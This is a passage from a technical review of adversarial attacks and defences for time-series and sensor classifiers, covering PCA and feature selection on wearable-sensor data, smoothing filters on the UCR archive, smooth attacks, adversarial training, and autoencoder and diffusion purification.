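Alemany and Pissinou estimate that the data have between 9 and 11 intrinsic dimensions, and 11 components match that estimate. They argue that 18 components still leave the attacker too many directions that lead off the manifold, and that 6 components omit directions in which the data vary, so what the model learns covers the manifold poorly. In their account, feature selection fails because it doesn't map the data onto a lower-dimensional space, and candlesticks fail because they lose information. They add that reaching the intrinsic dimension does not guarantee perfect robustness.

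### Does intrinsic dimension explain the ranking?

The estimate of 9 to 11 comes from two simple methods. The upper figure is the number of channels that hold about 91% of the variance. For the lower figure, Alemany and Pissinou added channels in order of variance, retrained the network each time, and found that accuracy levelled off at about 94% with nine channels. They credit this method to Li and colleagues, but Li and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters and kept the inputs the same.

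Neither count corrects for redundancy as an estimate of m should. The variance count, for example, would treat the two thermometers on one metal plate as two dimensions. Both counts also describe only the 22 readings at one moment, while the network classifies windows of 2,200 numbers. The intrinsic dimension of those windows could be much higher than 11 if the movement varies within the window.

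The variance count also depends on units. MHealth records acceleration in metres per second squared, rotation in degrees per second and heart signals in millivolts. Converting rotation to radians per second would divide its variance by about 3,300 and could change which channels hold the most variance. If Alemany and Pissinou had scaled every channel to a standard deviation of one, any 11 of the 22 would hold exactly half the variance, so the 91% figure must come from some other scaling.

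Even if we accept an intrinsic dimension of 9 to 11, the feature selection results contradict the explanation. Measured on the transformed data, 11 selected channels have a codimension between 0 and 2, the same as 11 principal components, and nine selected channels have a codimension of 0. Both selections should have done about as well as the 11 components, but they made the network easier to attack than keeping all 22 channels did.

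Selecting channels also maps the data to a lower dimension, because it projects the data onto the axes of the channels that remain. The explanation therefore can't exclude selection on the grounds that it isn't a projection. Each principal component can draw on all 22 channels, so a sensor that PCA de-emphasizes still contributes slightly, while selection removes half of the sensors completely. A network that relies on nine sensors may have to give each one more weight, which is a plausible reason for its weakness. Counting dimensions would not reveal this, because it depends on how the network uses its inputs.

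The PCA results alone are also weak evidence that the best number of components matches the intrinsic dimension. Alemany and Pissinou tried three settings, and the middle one did best. A true optimum at 8 or 15 components could produce the same pattern.

### Three measures of robustness

The order of the PCA models reverses when they are compared by the attack budget needed for 30% success. The network with 18 components appears hardest to attack, at 0.76, followed by the baseline at 0.51 and the network with 11 components at 0.40. Taken at face value, the 11-component representation, which is closest to the intrinsic dimension, does worse than no transformation.

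The two robustness columns are hard to reconcile, however, and the percentages offer a way to check them. Every change in robustness is a multiple of 1/41. The gain of 24.39% is 10/41, and the losses are 3, 13, 18, 25 and 27 forty-firsts. This pattern suggests that the attack succeeded on 41% of windows for the baseline, and that each percentage is a relative change in a success rate rounded to a whole number. Alemany and Pissinou do not state the 41% in their text or table, so it remains an inference. Three details support it:

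- In the earlier version, they describe the largest loss, 65.85%, as an increase in attack success.
- Their plot of attack success has an axis marked up to 70%, and the highest implied rate is 68%.
- The next whole rate that gives multiples of 1/41 is 82%, which would put several of the other models above 100%.

Given the implied rates, the published budgets for PCA look odd. With 18 components, attack success would have to jump from 30% at ε = 0.76 to 59% at ε = 0.80. With 11 components, it would rise only from 30% to 31% while the budget doubled from 0.40 to 0.80. Swapping the two budgets removes both oddities. Attack success with 18 components then rises from 30% at 0.40 to 59% at 0.80, and with 11 components from 30% at 0.76 to 31% at 0.80. Alemany and Pissinou also write that the 18-component network did less well once ε exceeded 0.1, which fits a budget of 0.40 far better than one of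 0.76. The table probably has the two entries swapped. If so, 11 components come first on both measures and the reversal is a misprint.

Precision gives a third ranking, and a misprint can't explain this disagreement. Precision is the share of windows assigned a label that actually have it. The PCA networks had better precision than the baseline at budgets below about 0.65. Above 0.68, every transformation had worse precision than the baseline, including PCA with 11 components. So at ε = 0.80, the network with the lowest attack success rate has worse precision than the baseline.

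The many "no activity" windows could explain the disagreement. At ε = 0.80, all the precision scores are below about 0.3, but the baseline would still label about 58% of windows correctly if the inferred success rate is right. Both can be true if Alemany and Pissinou gave each label equal weight when averaging precision, so that rare activities count as much as "no activity". The attack may then have caused most of its errors on the activities themselves, which are what a user of such a system cares about.

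*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises comparing attacks by incompatible criteria, such as success at a fixed budget in one paper and median perturbation size in another. It favours whole curves of robust accuracy against budget. Curves would also have exposed the suspicious entries here, because a jump of 29 points over a budget increase of 0.04 is easier to spot on a plot than in a table.

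### Was the attack strong enough?

A success rate of 41% is low for a white-box attack with such a large budget. In the earlier version, Alemany and Pissinou say that they normalised the features, but not how. Suppose they scaled every reading to lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.80, the attacker can then change any reading, whatever its clean value, to any value between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker can therefore turn any clean window into any window whose readings all lie in that range. If the network gives at least two labels to such windows, at least one of them is wrong for any given clean window, so a perfect attack always succeeds.

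If they instead scaled each channel to a standard deviation of one, the argument is less strict, because the readings then have no fixed limits. But the attacker could still shift all 2,200 numbers by 0.8 standard deviations, each in the most damaging direction.

The most likely reason for the low rate is that the attack stopped too early. Alemany and Pissinou used an implementation from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library developed by IBM researchers. They report changing the learning rate and the confidence but don't give the number of iterations. The toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation lists a default of 10 iterations for this attack, and the 2020 version had the same default. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 10,000 when they compared objectives. Alemany and Pissinou's confidence setting of 0.5 also makes the search harder.

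An attack that stops after a few gradient steps measures how quickly those steps can find an error, not how far away the nearest error is. PCA rotates the inputs and changes their scale, which can slow the search even when the nearest error is no further away. This could partly explain the lower success rate with 11 components.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that would detect the problem. Doubling the number of iterations should not raise the success rate, and the budget should be increased until the attack succeeds every time. At large budgets, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. Alemany and Pissinou stop at ε = 1 and note that attack success keeps rising beyond it, so their plots do not show whether the attack ever reaches 100% success.

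Other work on wearable sensors also suggests that 41% is an underestimate. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, computed attacks on one activity-recognition model and tried them on others. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attacks transferred strongly in most cases. An attacker who can compute gradients on the target should do at least as well as one who reuses an attack computed on another model. The comparison is approximate because the data, models and attack budgets differ. Transfer also fell sharply when the two systems' data had different distributions.

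### What a budget of 0.80 allows

Alemany and Pissinou do not say whether ε applies to changes in the raw readings, which the transformation then processes, or to changes in the transformed numbers just before they enter the network. In a caption in the earlier version, they write that the attacker "knows and uses the distribution of this processed data", which suggests the transformed numbers. It is also unclear which norm they use, because they write that ε limits the sum of all perturbations, while the toolbox's attack limits each number separately, as the ℓ∞ norm does.

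The choice matters most for PCA. Suppose the attacker may change each of 11 unscaled components by up to ε. The matrix U holds the weights that link channels to components, so the change in raw channel j is

δⱼ = Uⱼ₁·δz₁ + Uⱼ₂·δz₂ + … + Uⱼ,₁₁·δz₁₁

The attacker maximizes δⱼ by giving every δz the size ε and the sign of its weight, which makes δⱼ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The squares of the 11 weights add up to at most 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √11, or about 3.3. Changing every component by ε can therefore move one raw channel by up to about 3.3ε. For ε = 0.80, that is 2.65, more than the whole range of a reading scaled between 0 and 1.

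Conversely, an attacker who changes all 22 raw readings by up to ε can move a single component by at least ε and by as much as √22·ε, or about 4.7ε. Neither attacker is strictly stronger, because a limit on the components and a limit on the readings each permit some changes that the other forbids.

The two thermometers show how measuring the attacker's budget in components can make PCA look more robust than it is. When the plate warms by one degree, both readings rise by 1, and the first principal component, which is their sum divided by √2, rises by 1.41. An attacker who wants to fake that warming needs a budget of 1 in raw readings, whether the model uses PCA or keeps only one thermometer. But if the experimenter measures the budget in components, the same false readings require a budget of 1.41, and the PCA model looks harder to attack than the model that keeps one thermometer. If 22 channels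 contributed equally to one component, the factor would be 4.7.

The other transformations behave differently. The table shows the most one network input can change when the attacker changes every raw reading by up to ε, assuming the transformed numbers keep the same scale.

| Transformation | Largest change in one network input |
|---|---|
| PCA | Between ε and 4.7ε, depending on the component |
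| Feature selection | ε |
| Candlesticks | ε, and the low can never exceed the high |
| Exponential moving average | ε for a long, constant shift, and ε/20 for one that alternates at every reading |

If Alemany and Pissinou attacked the transformed numbers directly, they gave the attacker extra freedom against candlesticks and moving averages. For example, a direct attack could set a candlestick's lowest value above its highest, which no real readings could do. Candlesticks may therefore be harder to attack by tampering with the sensors than the loss of 60.98% suggests. Against PCA, a direct attack may have given the attacker less freedom along the components that many channels share.

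This cannot explain all of the results, because the networks with 6 and 18 components would have had the same kind of advantage, and both did worse than the baseline at ε = 0.80. But it could explain part of the gap between PCA and feature selection, which is the comparison the argument about intrinsic dimension depends on most.

### A replication that could decide the question

All the evidence comes from one volunteer, one network design and one attack, and the results have no error bars. The whole-number success rates could mean that Alemany and Pissinou rounded their results, or that they attacked a round number of windows, such as 100. With 100 windows per model, the difference between 41% and 31% would have a standard error of almost 7 points, so chance could easily produce it. The full test set has 24,114 windows, but they overlap so much that they contain only about 241 windows' worth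 of separate data, so even attacking all of them would leave a standard error of more than 4 points.

Training also adds variation. Low-variance selection kept all nine channels that the random forest chose, plus two more, but its network had a clean accuracy of 91.32%, compared with 96.11% for the random forest selection. Since the extra channels take no information away, the gap of nearly five points suggests that retraining the same small network can give a noticeably different result. A ten-point gain in robustness might also disappear after retraining.

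A better experiment would train on nine volunteers and test on the tenth, repeating this until each volunteer had been the test subject. It would use non-overlapping windows and report results for the "no activity" label separately. It would also give every model the same two seconds of data and train each one several times from different random starting points.

The attacker would change the raw readings, with each channel scaled by its own standard deviation, and would treat the transformation as part of the model under attack. This is easy to do because PCA, feature selection and the moving average are linear, so gradients pass through them directly. A candlestick's highest and lowest values each come from a single reading, which receives the gradient. The experimenters would run projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack until more iterations made no difference, and would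 increase the perturbation budget until nearly every attack succeeded.

To test the role of intrinsic dimension, they would try every number of components from 1 to 22 and the same numbers of selected channels. They would also estimate m from whole windows with a neighbour-based method. Two more controls would separate the competing explanations. The first keeps all 22 components, which rotates the data without removing anything. If this model looks more robust than the baseline when the budget applies to components, but not when it applies to raw readings, the change of coordinates explains the difference. The second projects the readings onto 11 random directions, which lowers the dimension without favouring the directions in which the data vary most.

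If Alemany and Pissinou are right, robustness should peak near the intrinsic dimension for most volunteers, and the peak should move on a dataset with a different intrinsic dimension. If the gain came from a weak attack or from the choice of coordinates, the peak at 11 components should flatten or disappear. If PCA with 11 components still outperforms the baseline but 11 selected channels and 11 random directions do not, the benefit would depend on which directions the projection keeps, and the number of dimensions alone would be a poor guide for a defender.

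## Smoothing and filtering on the UCR time series archive

Filtering is the simplest way to apply the geometric idea because it doesn't require training or an estimate of intrinsic dimension. Most real signals change gradually, while a gradient-based attack moves each reading separately and usually produces a jagged line. A smoothing filter should therefore remove most of the attack and little of the signal. On the body-sensor recordings, a moving average made the network slightly easier to attack, but that result came from one volunteer and one small network. The UCR archive allows a much broader test because it contains labelled series from medicine, industry, food testing and other fields.

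### Attacks on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues let the attacker move every reading by up to 0.1. That is a small change: in eight of the datasets, the readings span about six units, according to Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *Improving Robustness of time series classifier with Neural ODE guided gradient based data augmentation*. The average accuracy losses of 43.2% for the one-step attack and 56.89% for the iterated one hide large differences between datasets. These are some of the worst affected:

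| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG (heart signals) | 100% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Adiac (outlines of microscopic algae) | 83.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 50Words (outlines of written words) | 73.2% | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| CricketX (hand movements) | 79.0% | 35.4% | 20.8% |

TwoLeadECG has only two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.4% means the attack flipped nearly every predicted label. The attacked series also cut the accuracy of a second network, not used in the attack, by 38.2% and 42.8%.

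At the other extreme, neither attack lowered accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, but the network's accuracy there was only 30% before the attacks. ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series, was also hard to attack. In the one example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted, the attacks worked only with a perturbation budget of at least 0.3.

Three of the six hardest datasets to attack contain simulated series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that their designers built them around differences that are obvious to a human and that small changes cannot hide. The formulas behind these three datasets also add random noise to every reading, so the training data vary in every direction and the network has to learn to ignore jagged changes. Under the geometric account, this would also explain why the datasets are hard to attack.

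### A low-pass filter is a projection

Any window of d readings is the sum of a constant and a set of waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles within the window, up to d/2:

xₜ = a₀ + Σₖ [ aₖ·cos(2πkt/d) + bₖ·sin(2πkt/d) ]

These waves are at right angles to each other, like principal components. An ideal low-pass filter keeps the constant and the waves with at most K cycles and deletes the rest, which projects the window onto 2K + 1 directions. The engineer chooses these directions in advance, whereas PCA finds its directions from the data.

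For a window of eight readings, a filter with K = 1 keeps three of the eight directions. The table shows what this filter does to two changes that use the same budget.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged change | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| After the filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
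| After the filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

The jagged change disappears. The slow one keeps 92% of its ℓ2 length, and its largest value even rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

As with PCA, an adaptive attacker can compute the gradient through the filter and use the whole perturbation budget on changes the filter does not remove. A filter therefore helps only to the extent that the network was using high frequencies.

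### Evidence that attacks use fast changes

In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fast changes are more efficient than slow ones. They trained five networks on the 128 datasets of the archive's 2018 edition. They started with SWAP, an iterated attack designed to raise the second most likely label just above the most likely one, and added a penalty on the slow part of the perturbation to force the attack towards high frequencies.

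Success rates barely changed, but the successful perturbations became 30% to 44% shorter, depending on the network. Part of that reduction could come from penalising size, which plain SWAP does not do. A version of SWAP that penalises total length gives a fairer comparison. On the three networks where that version kept its success rate, the high-frequency attack's perturbations were still 21% to 34% shorter. The networks were therefore more sensitive to fast changes than to slow ones, and the argument for filtering depends on this.

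Sarkar and colleagues tested this without using the network's gradient. They ranked each series' waves by strength, left the strongest ones (which held 90% of the energy) unchanged, and altered many of the rest. Accuracy fell sharply, which shows that the classifiers relied on weak waves, though these are not necessarily high-frequency.

Attacks also leave traces that simple detectors can find. In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on two measures of irregularity. One, sample entropy, rises when short stretches of a series stop resembling each other. Across 55 datasets on which detection beat chance, the detectors were right 86% of the time for the one-step attack and 82% for the iterated one, compared with 50% for guessing.

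But a visible trace does not prove that a filter will stop the attack. Li and colleagues also placed a Gaussian filter, which replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, in front of the same five networks. The attacker's change passed through the filter at every step of the attack, so the attack took the defence into account.

| Network | SWAP, no filter | SWAP, with filter | High-frequency attack, no filter | High-frequency attack, with filter |
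|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.6% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| MACNN | 58.0% | 48.1% | 59.4% | 48.6% |
| ResNet18 | 90.7% | 80.7% | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| TS2V | 65.1% | 52.5% | 65.3% | 52.4% |

*Attack success rates.*

Smoothing lowered attack success by 1 to 13 percentage points. More surprisingly, the high-frequency attack did about as well as plain SWAP with the filter in place, and with shorter changes. A Gaussian filter only shrinks fast waves, and a network trained on its output can learn large weights for whatever is left. A filter that deleted fast waves should have weakened the high-frequency attack most.

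Adding random noise to the input instead of smoothing it cut SWAP's success by 2 to 15 points. That figure is harder to trust because the noise also makes each gradient random. A stronger attack would average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

### Putting smoothness into the attack

An attacker who expects a filter, or a person looking at a plot, can ask for a smooth change from the start. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, observed that the iterated attack produces a sawtooth, because clipping holds many readings at exactly +ε or −ε. Their smooth gradient method searches for the perturbation r that minimises

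−μ·D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α·‖r‖₂ + λ·Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attack has moved those probabilities:

D(f(x), f(x + r)) = Σ_c f(x)_c · log( f(x)_c / f(x + r)_c )

The first term rewards a change in the output, the second keeps the perturbation short, and the third penalises every jump between neighbouring readings. In the eight-reading example, the jumps add up to 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 for the jagged change and 0.2 for the slow one, so the slow change incurs a seventh of the penalty for the same length. Pialla and colleagues set μ, α and λ to 1.

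They attacked InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, on all 128 datasets. The smooth attack succeeded less often than the same attack without the third term on almost every dataset, and about as often as the iterated sign attack overall. They show these comparisons as plots, without averages. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, the paper that introduced that attack, ran the methods again on the same kind of network and give the figures:

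| Attack | Success rate | Average length of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 45.2% | 1.98 |
| Basic iterative method | 43.5% | 1.13 |
| Gradient method, no penalties | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| Gradient method, length penalty | 37.4% | 0.63 |
| Gradient method, length and smoothness penalties | 32.4% | 0.57 |
| SWAP, no penalties | 53.4% | 0.77 |
| SWAP, length penalty | 52.3% | 0.54 |

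The smooth attack's success rate is 12 points lower than the unpenalised version's. The length penalty accounts for 7 of those points and smoothness for the other 5, or roughly one success in eight.

How much less often the smooth attack succeeds depends on its settings. Dong and colleagues used λ = 0.1, a tenth of the original value, and Pialla and colleagues found on two datasets that a larger λ makes the attack fail more often. Dong and colleagues also capped every change at 0.1, while the original smooth attack appears to limit size only through its penalties. This difference may be why the smooth attack matched the iterated attack in one paper and fell 11 points behind in the other.

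The absolute success rates are probably also too low. The one-step attack did slightly better than 1,000 small steps, which is a warning sign that the iterated attack is working poorly. According to Dong and colleagues, the gradient method also targets a random wrong label, which may be far away. SWAP targets the nearest competing label, and this raises the success rate by more than smoothness lowers it. A smooth version of SWAP would therefore be a better test of how much smoothness protects.

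Smooth changes were also harder to detect. Pialla and colleagues trained a small network to tell clean series from attacked ones. It was right 62.0% of the time for the iterated attack and 54.5% of the time for the smooth attack, which is barely better than guessing.

Large smooth changes may also make the original label incorrect. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on about 20 datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier that stretches series into alignment. On most datasets, it usually gave the attacked series the same label as the clean one. On three, it assigned every attacked series to a single class, which Pialla and colleagues take as a sign that the true class had changed. But the attack may have fooled this classifier too, since Karim and colleagues had already shown that classifiers of this type are vulnerable.

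A perturbation can survive a filter without being smooth if it uses frequencies that the filter must keep. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda (2022) built a single reusable perturbation mostly from frequencies already present in the data. Other attacks match richer properties of real series.

### Adversarial training and a cheaper ensemble

Adversarial training is the standard defence to compare with filtering. Pialla and colleagues added one smooth adversarial copy of every training series and retrained InceptionTime. The smooth attack then succeeded less often on 122 of the 128 datasets, and never succeeded on 72 of them. But a penalised attack can fail because the penalties outweigh the gain, so a small, smooth change might still work on those 72 datasets. They also tested the retrained network only against the attack used in its training.

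Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, looked for something cheaper. Each of five defences alters the series just before the network reads it, in training and in use:

- jitter adds uniform random noise to about three quarters of the readings
- random zeroing sets about half of the readings to zero
- segment zeroing blanks out short stretches
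- Gaussian noise disturbs every reading
- smoothing applies a Gaussian filter ten readings wide

On InceptionTime, smoothing reduced clean accuracy the least, from 82.3% to 81.3%, while the other four reduced it by between 4 and 7 points. None of the five increased training time by more than about 14%. Han does not report how any of them performed alone under attack, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the filter.

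The accuracy figures under attack are for two combinations of the defences. One picks a defence at random, or none, on each pass through the data. The other averages the outputs of six networks, one trained with each defence and one with none. Han compared both with defensive distillation and with adversarial training on projected gradient descent. Every attack could change each reading by at most 0.1.

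| InceptionTime | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Random choice | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 62.1% | 83.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 48.6% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 45.3% | 57.7% | 48.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 43.7% | 53.8% | 45.7% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| Gradient method | 47.8% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
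| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| Training time (no defence = 1) | 1 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

The ensemble beats adversarial training on five of the six attacks and takes 29% as long to train. However, it has to run six networks for every prediction, and the training time doesn't include that computation.

The ensemble's lead also comes partly from its higher clean accuracy. Under projected gradient descent, the ensemble keeps 66.6% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network keeps 66.7%. On ResNet18, which Han tested on a subset of the archive, the ensemble is more accurate under all six attacks, but the adversarially trained network keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under five.

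All six attacks were white-box and used gradients, but Han describes none as adaptive. This matters because Han says the random defences work by disrupting the attacker's gradient, a weakness that Athalye and colleagues exploited in image defences. An adaptive attack would average the gradient over many random alterations and, for the ensemble, over all six networks. The attacks also don't seem to include a smooth one. Han calls the gradient method a "smooth attack", but Pialla and colleagues use "gradient method" for the version without the smoothness penalty.

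The distillation column is another reason for caution, because distillation appears to help against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which defeated it completely on images. The original attack did not limit the change to each reading, which may explain some of the difference, but Han's version may also be weaker.

### Smooth series and real series

The one-point loss from smoothing suggests that fast waves carry little useful information in the average UCR dataset, but individual datasets vary widely. Kim and colleagues' detectors were right at least 98% of the time on OliveOil, whose smooth chemical spectra make a jagged change easy to spot. On ECG200, a set of heartbeats, they were right only 50% to 68% of the time. A healthy heartbeat contains a sharp spike, and a worn bearing produces a series of them, so sudden jumps can be the most informative part of a recording.

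If a clean window contains a single spike of height 1, the eight-reading filter lowers it to 0.375 and spreads the rest over its neighbours, because a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. A set of windows that differ only in where that spike falls has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet no low-pass filter can keep them intact. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar warn in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* that engineers have to tune low-pass filters carefully to avoid harming the signal.

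For smooth signals, the slow waves span a space that contains the data manifold but has many more dimensions. For example, the windows of a tone with varying pitch have two intrinsic dimensions but span about 16 slow directions. A filter that keeps all 16 removes every faster change, but at any point on the manifold, an attacker can still use about 14 smooth directions that lead off the manifold.

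## Autoencoders and diffusion models that repair the input

Purification repairs each input before it reaches the classifier or forecaster, so engineers can add it without retraining that model. When the data lies on a curved manifold, PCA and low-pass filters leave in some off-manifold perturbations. Purification tries to remove these using a model of clean data that follows the curve.

### Projecting onto a curved surface

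An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses a window x into a code z of k numbers, and the decoder D rebuilds a window from the code:

z = E(x)  and  x̂ = D(z)

Training adjusts both networks to make ‖x − x̂‖² small on clean windows. If both networks are linear, the best autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA. A nonlinear decoder can produce a curved surface of at most k dimensions, and every repaired window lies on that surface.

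Suppose a sensor records a pure tone of height 1 and takes a reading every quarter of a cycle. Each pair of successive readings is a point on a circle of radius 1. PCA keeps both directions, so it removes nothing. An ideal autoencoder stores only the angle and moves every pair to the nearest point on the circle. If the clean pair is (0.6, 0.8) and an attacker adds 0.1 to both readings, the repaired pair is (0.614, 0.789), and the change shrinks from a length of 0.141 to 0.018. But if the attacker moves the pair along the circle, by adding 0.08 to the first reading and subtracting 0.06 from the second, almost the whole change remains.

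A trained autoencoder does not necessarily map its input to the nearest point on the data manifold. For the two thermometers on one metal plate, an encoder that copies the first reading and a decoder that outputs it twice reconstruct every clean pair perfectly. If an attacker raises the first reading by half a degree and lowers the second by half a degree, both repaired readings are half a degree too high. The repair has turned an off-manifold change, which the classifier might have ignored, into a realistic one. An encoder that averaged the readings would have removed the attack, but training on clean pairs alone does not favor averaging over copying, because both reconstruct those pairs perfectly.

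A denoising autoencoder learns to remove corruption because it is trained to turn corrupted inputs back into the clean originals. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) compared denoising with dimensionality reduction on handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut accuracy from 98% to 2.55%. On the attacked images, a classifier given only a 40-number code reached 46.29%, while a denoising autoencoder restored accuracy to 95.96%.

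However, the denoiser had been trained on attacks against the same classifier. When the attacks came from a different network, average accuracy across all attack budgets fell from 95.55% to 78.37%, even though these attacks did less damage to the undefended classifier. The denoiser had partly learned one network's attack pattern instead of the structure of the data. In both cases, the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

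Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026), in *ADS Guard*, used an autoencoder to protect classifiers that judge from a building's sensors whether a room is occupied. An attacker might want to make the room look empty to hide an intruder. Each window holds 20 successive readings of quantities such as temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide, and the autoencoder compresses it to 32 numbers. If x′ is an attacked copy of x, training minimises

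‖x − D(E(x))‖² + 0.01 · ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²

with the first term averaged over all readings. The second term addresses the thermometer problem, because it penalises an encoder whose code moves when somebody attacks the input. The attacked copies came from a one-step attack on a separate network. For each dataset, Chaudhari and colleagues trained one autoencoder and used it with five kinds of classifier. These are results for two of them:

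| Task and classifier | One-step attack | After repair | Iterated attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied or empty, LSTM | 70.9% | 90.5% | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Occupied or empty, fully connected | 72.9% | 91.8% | 69.7% | 92.3% |
| Three occupancy levels, LSTM | 37.3% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 51.7% |
| Three occupancy levels, fully connected | 27.8% | 55.4% | 25.2% | 55.8% |

*Accuracy. The attacker could change each reading by 0.3 standard deviations in the first two rows and 0.2 in the others.*

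The attacks in the table do not account for the autoencoder. Chaudhari and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which do. These usually reduced accuracy further, but they report that the defence still helped. For a few models, the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one, so it missed errors that an attacker could still cause. Adversarial training protected some classifiers better than the autoencoder did and others worse, but it requires retraining each classifier.

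### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. Purification uses only part of this process:

1. Add random noise to the input x. After t steps the noisy version is xₜ = √(1 − σ²) · x + σ · n, where n is Gaussian noise with variance one and σ² is the total noise variance.
2. Run the network backwards for t steps. At each step it estimates and removes a little of the noise.
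3. Give the result to the classifier.

Adding enough noise makes a clean window and its attacked copy nearly indistinguishable, and the network then rebuilds a plausible window from what they still share.

A simple case shows why the amount of noise matters. Suppose clean data have a bell-shaped distribution with variance λ along some direction. Ignoring the slight rescaling in step 1, the best reconstruction keeps on average a share

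λ / (λ + σ²)

of any departure from the mean in that direction, whether it comes from the signal or the attacker.

| Direction | σ² = 0.001 | σ² = 0.03 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main movement, λ = 1 | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| Fine detail, λ = 0.01 | 91% | 25% | 1% |
| Almost unused, λ = 0.001 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Too little noise leaves half of an attack along the almost unused direction in place, while too much removes half of the main movement. The middle setting removes nearly all of that attack, but also three quarters of the fine detail. For such data, purification is a gradual version of PCA. It can do better than PCA on a curved manifold, because the directions it suppresses can differ from one window to the next.

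*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on two public collections of network traffic. Its classifier labels traffic as benign or malicious from computed features, not from a series of readings, so the evidence applies only indirectly to time series. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.03 cut accuracy from 86% to 2%. Repairing the data with 44 diffusion steps raised accuracy on attacked data to 78% but lowered it on clean data to 80%. Beyond 90 steps, the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, and both kept falling. After 600 steps, the repaired data were too noisy to classify.

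Larger attacks took more noise to remove, and Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best total noise variance, about 0.03, is close to the attacker's budget. The match is probably a coincidence, because a variance of 0.03 means a standard deviation of 0.17, nearly six times the largest change the attacker made to any feature. Also, their most accurate schedule on one dataset did best after 43 steps that each added a variance of 0.0001, for a total of only about 0.004.

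They also chose the number of steps that gave the highest accuracy on the attacked test data, which a defender would not have. The best number depends on the attack. On one dataset, it was 17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and accuracy still reached only 73.9%, the lowest among five attacks. All five attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the results don't show how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about the diffusion model.

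There is less work on sensor series. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion models to purify the sensor data that classifiers use to identify events on a power grid. Purification studies seem to be rare for electrocardiograms and wearable sensors. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) instead defends heart-signal classifiers with an ensemble of networks trained to rely on different features, and leaves the input unchanged.

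### Two defences for electricity forecasts

Utilities increasingly forecast demand with large pretrained models that they cannot retrain, so a defence has to work on the input. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, from December 2025, describes a detector for tampered inputs that splits a series into interleaved parts, such as the odd and even readings, and forecasts from each. An attack tuned to the full series usually loses its effect on the parts, so their forecasts differ. The detector rejects the series if the correlation between the forecasts falls below a threshold set on clean data.

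The researchers tested the detector on hourly transformer temperatures from China and electricity use in northern Illinois and Romania, with three forecasting models. On the Illinois data, an attack that only queries the model raised the mean absolute error of TimesFM, Google's forecasting model, from 0.257 to 0.425, and white-box projected gradient descent raised it to 0.665. The detector missed 1% of the attacked series from each attack and wrongly rejected 3.9% of clean ones. Across the main tests, it missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacks and rejected between 0% and 7.2% of clean series. Some of these rates come from small samples, including a 3% miss rate based on two missed series out of 66.

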